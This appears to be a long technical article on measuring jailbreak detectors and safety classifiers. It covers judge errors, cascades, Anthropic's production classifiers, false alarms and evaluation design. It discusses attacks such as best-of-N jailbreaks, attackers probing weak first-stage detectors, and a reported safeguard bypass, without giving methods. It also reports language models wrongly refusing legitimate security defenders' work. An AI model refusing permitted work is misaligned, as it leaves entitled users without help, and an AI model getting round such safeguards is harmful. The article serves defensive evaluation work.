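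Published failure rates are now low enough for labelling errors to matter. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed a 1.4% chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7%, about four times as high. If a judge caught 90% of harmful responses and wrongly labelled 1% of harmless ones as harmful, the corrected rates would be 0.45% and 5.3%, nearly a twelvefold difference. If it wrongly labelled only 0.1% of harmless responses, the difference would remain about fourfold.

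### False successes in repeated sampling

False labels accumulate under the any-of-k rule in the same way as real jailbreak outputs. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label among $k$ harmless responses is $1-(1-b)^k$:

| Harmless responses | At 1 false label per 1,000 | At 2 false labels per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
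| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Labelling errors distort the count of successful prompts less when they cluster on certain prompts. For instance, the judge might mislabel 1% of the harmless responses to a tenth of the prompts, perhaps because those prompts bring out odd phrasing, and none of the responses to the rest. Its average error rate would still be one in 1,000, but after 1,000 samples per prompt, about 10% of prompts would have a false success, compared with 63% if the errors were spread evenly across prompts.

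Attacks that use the judge's scores can make the distortion worse, because they search for responses that the judge labels harmful. They may find the judge's mistakes as well as real jailbreak outputs. If they do find mistakes, the judge's error rate on a random sample of harmless responses underestimates its error rate on the responses that the attack selects.

### What happens when people label only the flagged responses

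*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 study later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how well judges work on attacks, using five ways of requesting harmful help from four open models. One of the five, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. The StrongREJECT judge, a model trained to score harmfulness, screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had called harmful.

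The human labellers scored responses on a five-point scale, from 1 for outright refusal to 5 for full compliance. They counted anything from 3 upwards as harmful, including incomplete help with heavy caveats. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count. A judge that counts only useful help as harmful would label some of these responses differently while correctly applying its own definition.

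The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but its text gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harm scores. If so, people agreed with only 22% of StrongREJECT's harmful labels in this sample, close to the 18% in the example above.

The researchers then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Many of the results were close to chance. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge had a ROC-AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so a different threshold couldn't have made it reliable.

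These scores measure accuracy only on responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, not on ordinary outputs. An exact copy of StrongREJECT would label all the flagged responses harmful and score 50% on the balanced subset, however accurate it was on other responses. A judge that shares some of StrongREJECT's mistakes would also look worse than it is. Suppose a second judge catches 90% of harmful responses, mislabels half of the 1,990 false positives among the 2,440 labelled positives in the earlier table, and mislabels 1% of the other harmless responses. It would be right 70% of the time on a balanced sample of the flagged responses, but 94% of the time on a balanced sample drawn from all 100,000 responses.

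The near-chance results still matter when using a second judge to remove the first one's false positives, since those are the responses it must classify. Voting may not help much either. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. If their errors were independent, their accuracy would have been about the same in both cases. The paper also found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

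Multiplying attack success rates by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful lowered them sharply for several methods. In one comparison, best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least. The adjustment assumes that each success rests on one flagged response, which is reasonable if the attack stops at the first one. When a prompt has produced several flagged responses, the adjustment lowers the rate too much, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful.

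The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. If each independently had about an 18% chance of being harmful, ten of them would include at least one real jailbreak output about 87% of the time. But if the model never answers a request harmfully, all ten are false positives, so it is safer to have a person read them.

### Labelling responses that the judge passed

A reviewer who reads only flagged responses can find the judge's false positives but not the harmful responses it missed. In the example, multiplying the observed rate of 2.44% by the 18.4% of flagged responses that are harmful gives 0.45%, slightly below the true rate of 0.5%. If the judge caught only 20% of harmful responses, the same calculation would give 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate.

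*A Coin Flip for Safety* left unflagged responses unlabelled because nearly all of them are harmless and human labelling is expensive. But a random sample of them can be fairly small. In the example, people could label 1,200 of the 2,440 flagged responses and 2,800 of the 97,560 unflagged ones. They would find about 221 harmful responses among the flagged ones and one or two among the others. Scaling each count up to its group's full size and adding the results gives an estimate of the total number of harmful responses, with a standard error of about 10%. This takes 4,000 labels, while a simple random sample would need 20,000 for the same precision.

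Each labelled response from the passed group represents about 35 responses, so finding one harmful response adds about 35 to the estimated total. About a quarter of samples drawn this way from the passed group would contain no harmful responses, and the evaluator should then report an upper bound on the misses rather than assume there were none. The same weights apply when estimating the detector's detection rate, because without them the misses would be heavily undercounted.

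Another method, called PPI++, starts with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives it as

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{test}} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of a human-labelled sample that people call harmful, $\hat{p}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of that sample that the judge calls harmful, and $\hat{p}_{\text{test}}$ is the judge's share for the full set. The factor $\lambda$ controls how much the judge's labels count. For the judge in the example, the best value is about 0.18. Suppose people find 0.56% of their sample harmful, and the judge flags 2.60% of the sample but 2.44% of the full set. The sample probably contains slightly too many harmful responses, and the estimate becomes $0.56 + 0.18 \times (2.44 - 2.60)$, or 0.53%.

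This avoids the extreme estimates that the Rogan–Gladen correction can produce, because $\lambda$ is near zero when the judge's labels are useless. With a simple random sample, however, it would reduce the number of human labels needed here by only about 16%. Sampling flagged responses more heavily reduces the number much further when positives are rare.

Human labelling errors can undo these gains. *A Coin Flip for Safety* bought labels from an outside company, checked 90 of them and agreed with 95%. An error rate of a few percent does limited damage among flagged responses, where a fair share are harmful, but far more among passed responses, where almost none are. If people wrongly called 1% of the 2,800 passed responses harmful, they would add 28 false cases to the one or two real ones, and scaling up from the sample would nearly triple the estimated total. A second person should therefore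 read every passed response that the first calls harmful, which here means only about 30 extra readings. Neither reader should know what the judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it.

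## Screening in stages and deciding what an alarm is worth

A research team can pay people to read a few thousand flagged responses, but no chatbot service can have people read millions of conversations a day. Running its most accurate detector on all of them may also cost too much. A service can work around both limits with a *cascade*, in which a cheap detector scores every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive detector.

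If the first detector costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$ and the first escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

If the first detector uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second uses 100, and 5% of exchanges are escalated, screening in stages takes an average of 6 units per exchange, compared with 100 for running the second detector on everything. The first detector can use a low threshold because escalating a harmless exchange uses some extra compute but doesn't inconvenience the user.

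### When the evidence multiplies

Suppose the first detector escalates 95% of jailbreak outputs and 5% of harmless conversations. The second, run alone, flags 95% and 1%. If their errors are independent within each class, the rates multiply:

$$d = d_1 d_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2.$$

The cascade then catches 90% of jailbreak outputs and flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. The stages' $d/f$ ratios also multiply, which raises the ratio from 95 for the second detector alone to about 1,800 for the cascade.

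Independence within each class means that a false alarm from one detector doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and likewise for misses. Real detectors tend to stumble over the same cases. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations are security questions, of which the first detector escalates 80% and the second flags 40%. On everything else their false-alarm rates are about 3.5% and 0.2%, so the averages are still 5% and 1%. In a million conversations with 100 jailbreak outputs:

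| Arrangement | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Cascade, independent errors | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Cascade, shared trouble with security questions | 90 | 6,470 | 1.4% |

Two detectors with the same average error rates can make a very good cascade or a mediocre one, depending on how their errors overlap. If each detector misses 5% of jailbreak outputs, the cascade catches 95% when both miss the same ones, but only about 90% when their misses are independent. An ideal pair would make different mistakes on harmless conversations and the same mistakes on harmful ones.

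An attacker can also change the first detector's error rate. If an attack gets 90% of harmful exchanges past it, the cascade catches at most 10%, however good the second detector is.

### Reusing what the model has already computed

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), tested cheap first stages for Anthropic. Their detectors judged only prompts, and looked for attempts to get help with biological weapons. One was a probe, the small classifier that works on a model's activations. It gave each token a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 and kept a running average:

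$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}.$$

Each prompt's score was the highest value its running average reached. If five tokens in a row score 1 in a 1,000-token prompt and the rest score 0, the running average peaks at 0.97, while the plain average is 0.005. The plain average did worse than even the smallest separate classifier in the study. The running average added almost no computation and did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model.

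The researchers used this probe as the first stage and the largest classifier as the second, which cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. In some settings the cascade even did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. They attribute this to the two stages making uncorrelated errors, so that the first stage removes many of the second stage's false alarms but few of its correct ones.

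They measured performance over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. This is more relevant than a full ROC-AUC, but these rates are still higher than a large service could tolerate. The prompts they used also came from attackers who were working against different detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade's gain on a fixed test may disappear once attackers look for ways past the weaker first stage.

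### The production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, took the idea into production. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works as the model writes:

1. At each token, a linear probe turns the model's activations into a score.
2. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens.
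3. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, fine-tuned to recognise harmful exchanges.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

During training, this smoothing averages scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so one token that scores 5 among zeros raises the average to only about 0.3. In use, the researchers replace the window with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

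Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe scores each token. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If the same opening led to harm in half the training examples, ordinary training would make the probe assign that opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by the exponential of its smoothed score, so a token scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The harmless opening then has little influence on training. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm cuts off the response.

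The final score is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Each $z$ is a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the weighted average is −0.25, and a system with a threshold of zero would let the exchange through. If the classifier gives −2 instead, the average is 0.2, and the system would refuse. Adding logits multiplies the odds, so a plain sum would be right if the scores were calibrated and their evidence independent. The weighted average ranks exchanges in nearly the same order as the sum because its weights are almost equal. The 2025 cascade had discarded the probe's score after escalation.

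On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with the Haiku classifier caught more attacks. But precision depends on whether their false alarms on ordinary traffic are independent, and this result doesn't show that they are. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

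From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system as a *shadow deployment*, a trial in which a detector scores live traffic alongside the system in use. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared over 99% of the queries it received.

The 2025 system had a reported flag rate of 0.38%, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic:

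| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange detector alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system refused more traffic than the two designs before it. Its clear advantage is its lower cost, which the cost formula explains. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first cost a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, which implies that running the second on all traffic would cost about 64 on the table's scale. With a nearly free probe screening first and escalating 5.5% of traffic, the cost is $0.055 \times 64 \approx 3.5$.

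The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the production system in about 1,700 hours of work. An attack counted as serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions, each scoring at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer. If the production system were only as robust as the cascade of two classifiers, testers would have found one or none about half the time. If it were only as robust as the older design, the chance of finding so few would be 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't when one person refines the same attack for days.

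Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts also doesn't mean that the detector's miss rate is one in 198,000. Many attempts may go into finding one vulnerability, and the model itself may refuse attempts that the detector would have missed.

### What 500 flags in a million can mean

The flag rate does limit precision, however. Correct alarms can't outnumber harmful conversations, so precision can't exceed the base rate $\pi$ divided by the flag rate. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a million would contain 10 harmful ones. A flag rate of 0.05% would produce 500 flags, of which at most 10, or 2%, could be correct. At least 490 would be false, so the false-alarm rate would be at least 0.049%. This is close to the flag rate only because harmful conversations are so rare.

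If the base rate is higher than the flag rate, the limit on precision is above 100% and has no effect, but the flag rate then limits detection. If 1,000 in a million conversations are harmful, 500 flags can catch at most half of them.

Both limits require the base rate and the flag rate to use the same unit. The published 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation may contain many. The base rate must also cover only the kind of harm the detector is meant to find. OpenAI's figure of 27 per 100,000 turns covers violent and non-violent wrongdoing, so we can infer little from it about how often people get help with biological weapons.

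An operator can measure precision directly by having people read a random sample of flagged completions. If 4 of 200 flags were correct, precision would be about 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 5%. Multiplying precision by the flag rate gives a lower limit on the base rate of harmful completions. With a flag rate of about 1 in 2,000, that limit would be about 1 in 100,000.

### The probability at which acting pays

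Whether 2% precision is acceptable depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular conversation is harmful, $C_F$ the cost of acting on a harmless one, and $C_M$ the cost of not acting on a harmful one. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

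If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an operator should act when the probability that a conversation is harmful reaches 50%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%, and the operator should act even though 999 out of 1,000 conversations at that probability are harmless.

The rule applies to each conversation, not to the average alarm. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so an alarm is worth acting on only if it has at least a 1% chance of being correct. If 10 of 500 alarms are correct, the average is 2%, which is above 1%. But if the 100 highest-scoring alarms include 9 of the correct ones, only 1 of the other 400 is correct, or 0.25%. The operator should raise the detector's score threshold to drop those 400.

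The same rule gives the strength of evidence an alarm needs. By Bayes' rule, the score must multiply the prior odds by more than

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, with a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator should block a conversation only if the detector's score multiplies the odds of harm by at least about 100. On a subject where a miss is a million times as bad, that threshold falls to 0.1. The operator should then block even an ordinary conversation by default, and let it through only if the score lowers the odds of harm at least tenfold.

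Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach to cybersecurity, where a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Neither post estimates how much harm false alarms and misses do, and it would be hard to do so. False alarms mostly harm users, while misses mostly harm other people. A company also hears about false alarms from annoyed customers but may never learn of a miss. That could lead it to set the threshold too high, although one public disaster would push it to lower the threshold.

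### Blocking, falling back, reviewing and logging

An operator can respond to an alarm in four main ways:

| Response to an alarm | If the alarm is correct | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The user gets no help | The user loses a legitimate answer |
| Fall back to a weaker model | The user gets only what the weaker model can give | The user gets an answer, perhaps a worse one |
| Human review | Staff can act, but perhaps too late | Staff lose time, and someone reads a private conversation |
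| Log only | The record may help an investigation | The service stores a harmless conversation for longer |

When a request sets off a detector, Fable 5 mostly falls back to a weaker model instead of blocking the request. At launch, the fallback was the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. If a fallback is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a block, and prevents the same harm, the 0.1% threshold above drops to 0.01%. But a fallback achieves nothing if the weaker model can give the same dangerous help. Anthropic uses both fallbacks and blocks for its Opus 5 models, depending on the type of detector. Those detectors also check files, search results and the model's memory, so a user can set one off with text that somebody else wrote.

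Human review costs about the same whether the alarm is correct or not, so its rule is slightly different. Reviewing pays when $p$ times the harm that a reviewer could prevent exceeds the cost of the reading. If reading one conversation takes five minutes, a million conversations require:

| Flag rate | Where the rate comes from | Conversations to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Anthropic's production system | 500 | 42 hours |
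| 0.38% | The 2025 system, as first reported | 3,800 | 317 hours |
| 1% | An illustrative monitor | 10,000 | 833 hours |
| 5% | Upper limit given for Fable 5 at launch | 50,000 | 4,167 hours |
| 5.5% | The production system's probe alone | 55,000 | 4,583 hours |

The table counts queries and sessions as conversations, so it gives only the rough scale of the work. At a 5% flag rate, one person would need two years of 40-hour weeks to read the flagged conversations from a total of one million. An operator with that rate has to respond to flags automatically and reserve human review for a sample or the most serious cases.

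Logging can use a more sensitive monitor because an alarm has no immediate effect on the user. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation just after responding and record any suspected harm, its category and its priority. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this system flagged 78% of the Fable 5 conversations flagged by a classifier that costs more to run, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another detector, so harm that both miss doesn't lower them. If the 1% applies to harmless conversations, the monitor adds about 10,000 false flags per million of them, and reviewers will depend heavily on the priority labels.

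Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for all traffic on its most capable models, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. Logging should not depend on blocking. The Next Web reports a fault in Anthropic's contractor programme, where a setting meant for internal use switched off both, so flagged exchanges never reached any review. Testers may have a good reason to turn off blocking, but a record of the alarms matters most when blocking is off.

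### Who gets the false alarms

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correct alarms, so it is a flag rate and only an upper limit on the share of sessions with false alarms. It also doesn't show how alarms are spread across users. A 5% rate could mean that every user gets a fallback in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 gets a fallback in every session.

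Data on refusals suggest that something closer to the second pattern is likely in security work. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes how Scale AI's security team analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Language models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied greatly by task:

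| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate detector. Every request came from a legitimate defender, so every refusal was a mistake. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, and a detector that responds to the same words could make the same mistakes. Campbell doesn't give the number of exchanges for each task, so some of the rates in the table may be based on few cases.

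Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. When the team removed such statements from a set of refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The comparison is fair only if the 21.8% comes from running the original prompts again, because a model will by chance answer some prompts that it refused the first time. A model could reasonably ignore the claim, since an attacker can type it as easily as a defender, but treating it as a sign of danger is harder to justify.

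The complaints about Fable 5 came from people whose work uses similar vocabulary. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the safeguards rerouted routine incident response and forensic tasks. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered them with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered them, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards. These anecdotes show where some of the false alarms occurred, but they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate.

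The angriest reaction was to a safeguard that users couldn't see. Anthropic had planned to reduce the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at building rival language models, without telling the user. After researchers and developers protested, it switched to a visible fallback (Fortune, 2026). Hidden safeguards also make false alarms harder to measure, because users can't report the ones they don't know about.

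### What changed after the complaints

Anthropic's first change, a new classifier for Fable 5, increased false alarms. Anthropic had suspended the model in mid-June because of US export controls, imposed after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the classifier affected many users because, as the company acknowledged, it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

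On 7 August Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad ends), but its post gives no detection rate. Since almost all biology questions are harmless, most of the fallbacks that disappeared were probably false alarms. But a classifier that had become worse at detecting harmful research could produce the same drop.

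Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* first claims 60% fewer false positives, but its details describe about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of that reduction comes from a new policy that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 30 of them for vulnerability searches that are now allowed, and the new ones intervene 40 times. Total interventions would fall by 60%, but interventions on the tasks still covered would fall from 70 to 40, or 43%.

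The complaints also mattered commercially. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The newer system cards, the safety reports that accompany each model, show that Anthropic still accepts extra false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also reports that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, and that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, also describes a wider margin, but as a temporary measure. Neither card's summary gives false-alarm rates for these comparisons.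 Under the cost rule, a more capable model justifies a lower threshold because a miss could do more harm.

Anthropic's other remedy is to offer security and life-science professionals, through verification programmes, versions of its models that block less of their work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of a later system card, describes the same arrangement, in which the restricted version has the same underlying model but more permissive safeguards. Vetting changes the prior odds of harm in a way that a sentence in the prompt can't. If harmful conversations are ten times rarer among vetted users, the same score gives a tenth of the odds of harm, so a block needs evidence ten times as strong.

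## What an evaluation must hold fixed to compare detectors

Four comparisons published in 2025 report very different results for Meta's Prompt Guard. It caught 87% of jailbreak attempts in the test by Piet and colleagues, 55% of the disguised harmful requests collected by Mariaccia and colleagues, and an average of 40% across nine attacks in the survey by Wang and colleagues. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, by Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), it flagged nearly every attack but also about 100% of harmless prompts, whereas Mariaccia and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

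The teams may have used different versions of Prompt Guard, and they used different attacks, harmless prompts and thresholds. If a buyer compared Prompt Guard's score from one of these tests with another detector's score from a different test, the difference would reflect the tests more than the detectors.

Two detectors are comparable when a difference between their scores can only come from the detectors or from chance. The evaluator therefore has to hold these things fixed:

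- the unit that the detectors score
- the model that writes the responses, and its sampling settings
- the number of samples per prompt
- the definition of a harmful response
- what the detectors may see
- the harmless cases
- the data used to set the threshold

A mismatch in any of them can reverse a ranking.

### The cases

Detectors must be compared using the same unit, such as turns or conversations, because false alarms cluster. Suppose every conversation has 20 turns. One detector flags 1 in 1,000 harmless turns at random, which amounts to about 2% of harmless conversations. Another flags 2 in 1,000 harmless turns, but only in the 1% of conversations that concern computer security. The second detector has twice the false alarm rate per turn, yet it flags at most 1% of harmless conversations. *TERM* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two monitors that check a response while the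 model writes it. One flagged 4.36% of harmless responses and the other 5.09%, but the first monitor's false alarms covered more of the tokens.

The model that writes the responses matters most for probes, which use its activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. ROC-AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of these cases, because an update that raises every score equally leaves the ranking intact. A text detector with a steady false-alarm rate of 5% would look worse than that probe before the update and much better after it. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless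 prompts returned the rate to its target in all nine first-phase comparisons where the researchers report trying it.

Sampling settings can also change which text-based detector performs better. A detector that recognises a model's usual opening for a harmful answer may do well at a low temperature, where the model nearly always opens the same way. At a higher temperature, openings vary more, and the same detector may do worse than one that classifies answers by their content.

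The number of samples per prompt changes which prompts count as positive. Take again the 100 attack prompts of which 10 produce harm half the time and 90 produce it once in 200 tries. One prompt detector flags only the 10 strong prompts, and another flags all 100. Under the any-of-k rule, their expected results are roughly:

| Samples per prompt | Positive prompts | F1, flags the 10 strong prompts | F1, flags everything |
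|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 45.5 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

With one sample, the alarms on weak prompts nearly all count as false. With 100 samples, many of the same alarms count as correct.

### The labels and the detector's view

Changing what counts as a positive case reverses a ranking in the results of Piet and colleagues. Their active monitoring detector, which looks for attacks that produce harm, missed 4.1% of the attempts that led to a harmful response but 18.5% of all attempts. Their summary table lists the 4.1% alongside a 13.1% miss rate for Prompt Guard, which appears to cover all attempts. Counted over all attempts, active monitoring does worse than Prompt Guard. Piet and colleagues don't give Prompt Guard's miss rate on successful attempts alone, the figure needed to tell which detector is better at finding jailbreak outputs.

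Two evaluators who intend the same definition may still use judges that label responses differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on one set of responses. JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT's judge 89.5% and HarmBench's 88.3%. If different judges score two detectors, a gap of a few points between the detectors could come entirely from the judges.

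The input a detector receives affects its false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the moderation tool WildGuard flagged more than 10% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts when it received only the prompt, and under 5% when it also received the response. A prompt-only detector with a 7% false-alarm rate would do better than WildGuard with the prompt alone, but worse than WildGuard with both. Comparing detectors that receive different inputs can help an operator choose a setup, but it doesn't show which detector is better at the same task.

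### The harmless cases and the threshold

The choice of harmless prompts can change which guardrail appears worst for ordinary users. Wang and colleagues used two harmless sets. AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions, and OR-Bench contains legitimate requests that look toxic. GradientCuff had the highest false-alarm rate on AlpacaEval, at 8.3%, but one version of SelfDefend had the highest on OR-Bench, at 22.1%.

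The threshold depends on harmless data too, usually a separate set. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) shows how much this can matter in intrusion detection, where some researchers set the threshold at the highest score among the harmless validation cases. If validation and test cases come from the same source, the expected number of false alarms is

$$\frac{N_{\text{test}}}{N_{\text{val}}+1},$$

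where $N_{\text{val}}$ and $N_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of harmless cases used for validation and testing. With 99 validation cases the false-alarm rate is about 1%, and with 9,999 it is about 0.01%. Two copies of one detector could therefore appear to differ a hundredfold. In one experiment, using only part of a day's validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, although the detector and its test scores were unchanged.

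The kind of validation data matters as much as the amount. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that work on a model's internal signals. They set the threshold for one of them, MTK, so that it flagged 5% of 200 curated instructions. On real users' prompts, the same threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. With a sample of only 200, the true rate on similar instructions could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. The rates on real prompts are above that range, so most of the rise probably comes from the change in prompts.

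On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks at a supposed 5% false-alarm rate, but it flagged 23.6% of the real users' prompts. A detector that caught 90% of attacks and flagged only 5% of those prompts would be far more usable, even though it would look worse in a results table.

### A test that works at any base rate

An evaluator doesn't need a test set with a realistic base rate, because the jailbreak outputs and the harmless cases can come from separate collections. A workable design has six steps:

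1. Choose one model with fixed settings and save its transcripts, so that every detector scores the same text. If some detectors are probes, save the activations too.
2. Collect several hundred jailbreak outputs from many different attacks, and have people check the labels.
3. Collect a large sample of ordinary harmless traffic and a separate set of borderline harmless cases, such as defenders' questions about malware.
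4. Use half of the ordinary traffic to set each detector's threshold at the same false-alarm rate, for example 0.1%.
5. Measure the false-alarm rate that each threshold gives on the other half. Report it with the detection rate, the false-alarm rate on borderline cases, and intervals for all three.
6. Calculate precision at several stated base rates, with the conversion described earlier.

Precision measured on a test set can be misleading if harmful requests are much rarer in deployment. *CT0* (2026) reports a precision of 98.4% for a cascade that caught 94.4% of harmful requests. The test had 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones, and the cascade flagged about 31 of the 210, a false-alarm rate of 14.8%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, if one request in 10,000 were harmful, only about one alarm in 1,570 would be correct.

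Measuring false-positive rates separately on ordinary and borderline conversations lets each operator weight them by its own traffic. Suppose one detector flags 0.05% of ordinary conversations and 1% of borderline ones, and another flags 0.01% and 10%. If borderline cases make up 0.1% of harmless traffic, the overall rates are 0.051% and 0.02%, so the second detector raises fewer false alarms. If they make up 1%, as they might at a company that serves security staff, the rates are 0.06% and 0.11%, so the first raises fewer. A single rate from a combined test set would not show that the ranking depends on the mix.

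Traffic assumed to be harmless also contains some jailbreak outputs, which distort thresholds set for very low false-alarm rates. At a base rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains about ten jailbreak outputs, and a threshold set to flag 0.01% of the sample flags ten conversations. An excellent detector would flag the real jailbreak outputs, so its threshold would be far too high, while a poor detector's threshold would be about right. Evaluators should therefore read each detector's highest-scoring conversations and remove the harmful ones before setting the threshold. This requires reading only a few dozen conversations per detector.

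### Two detectors that trade places

Suppose an evaluator runs this test on two invented detectors, X and Y, and gets these detection rates:

| False-alarm rate | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 60% |

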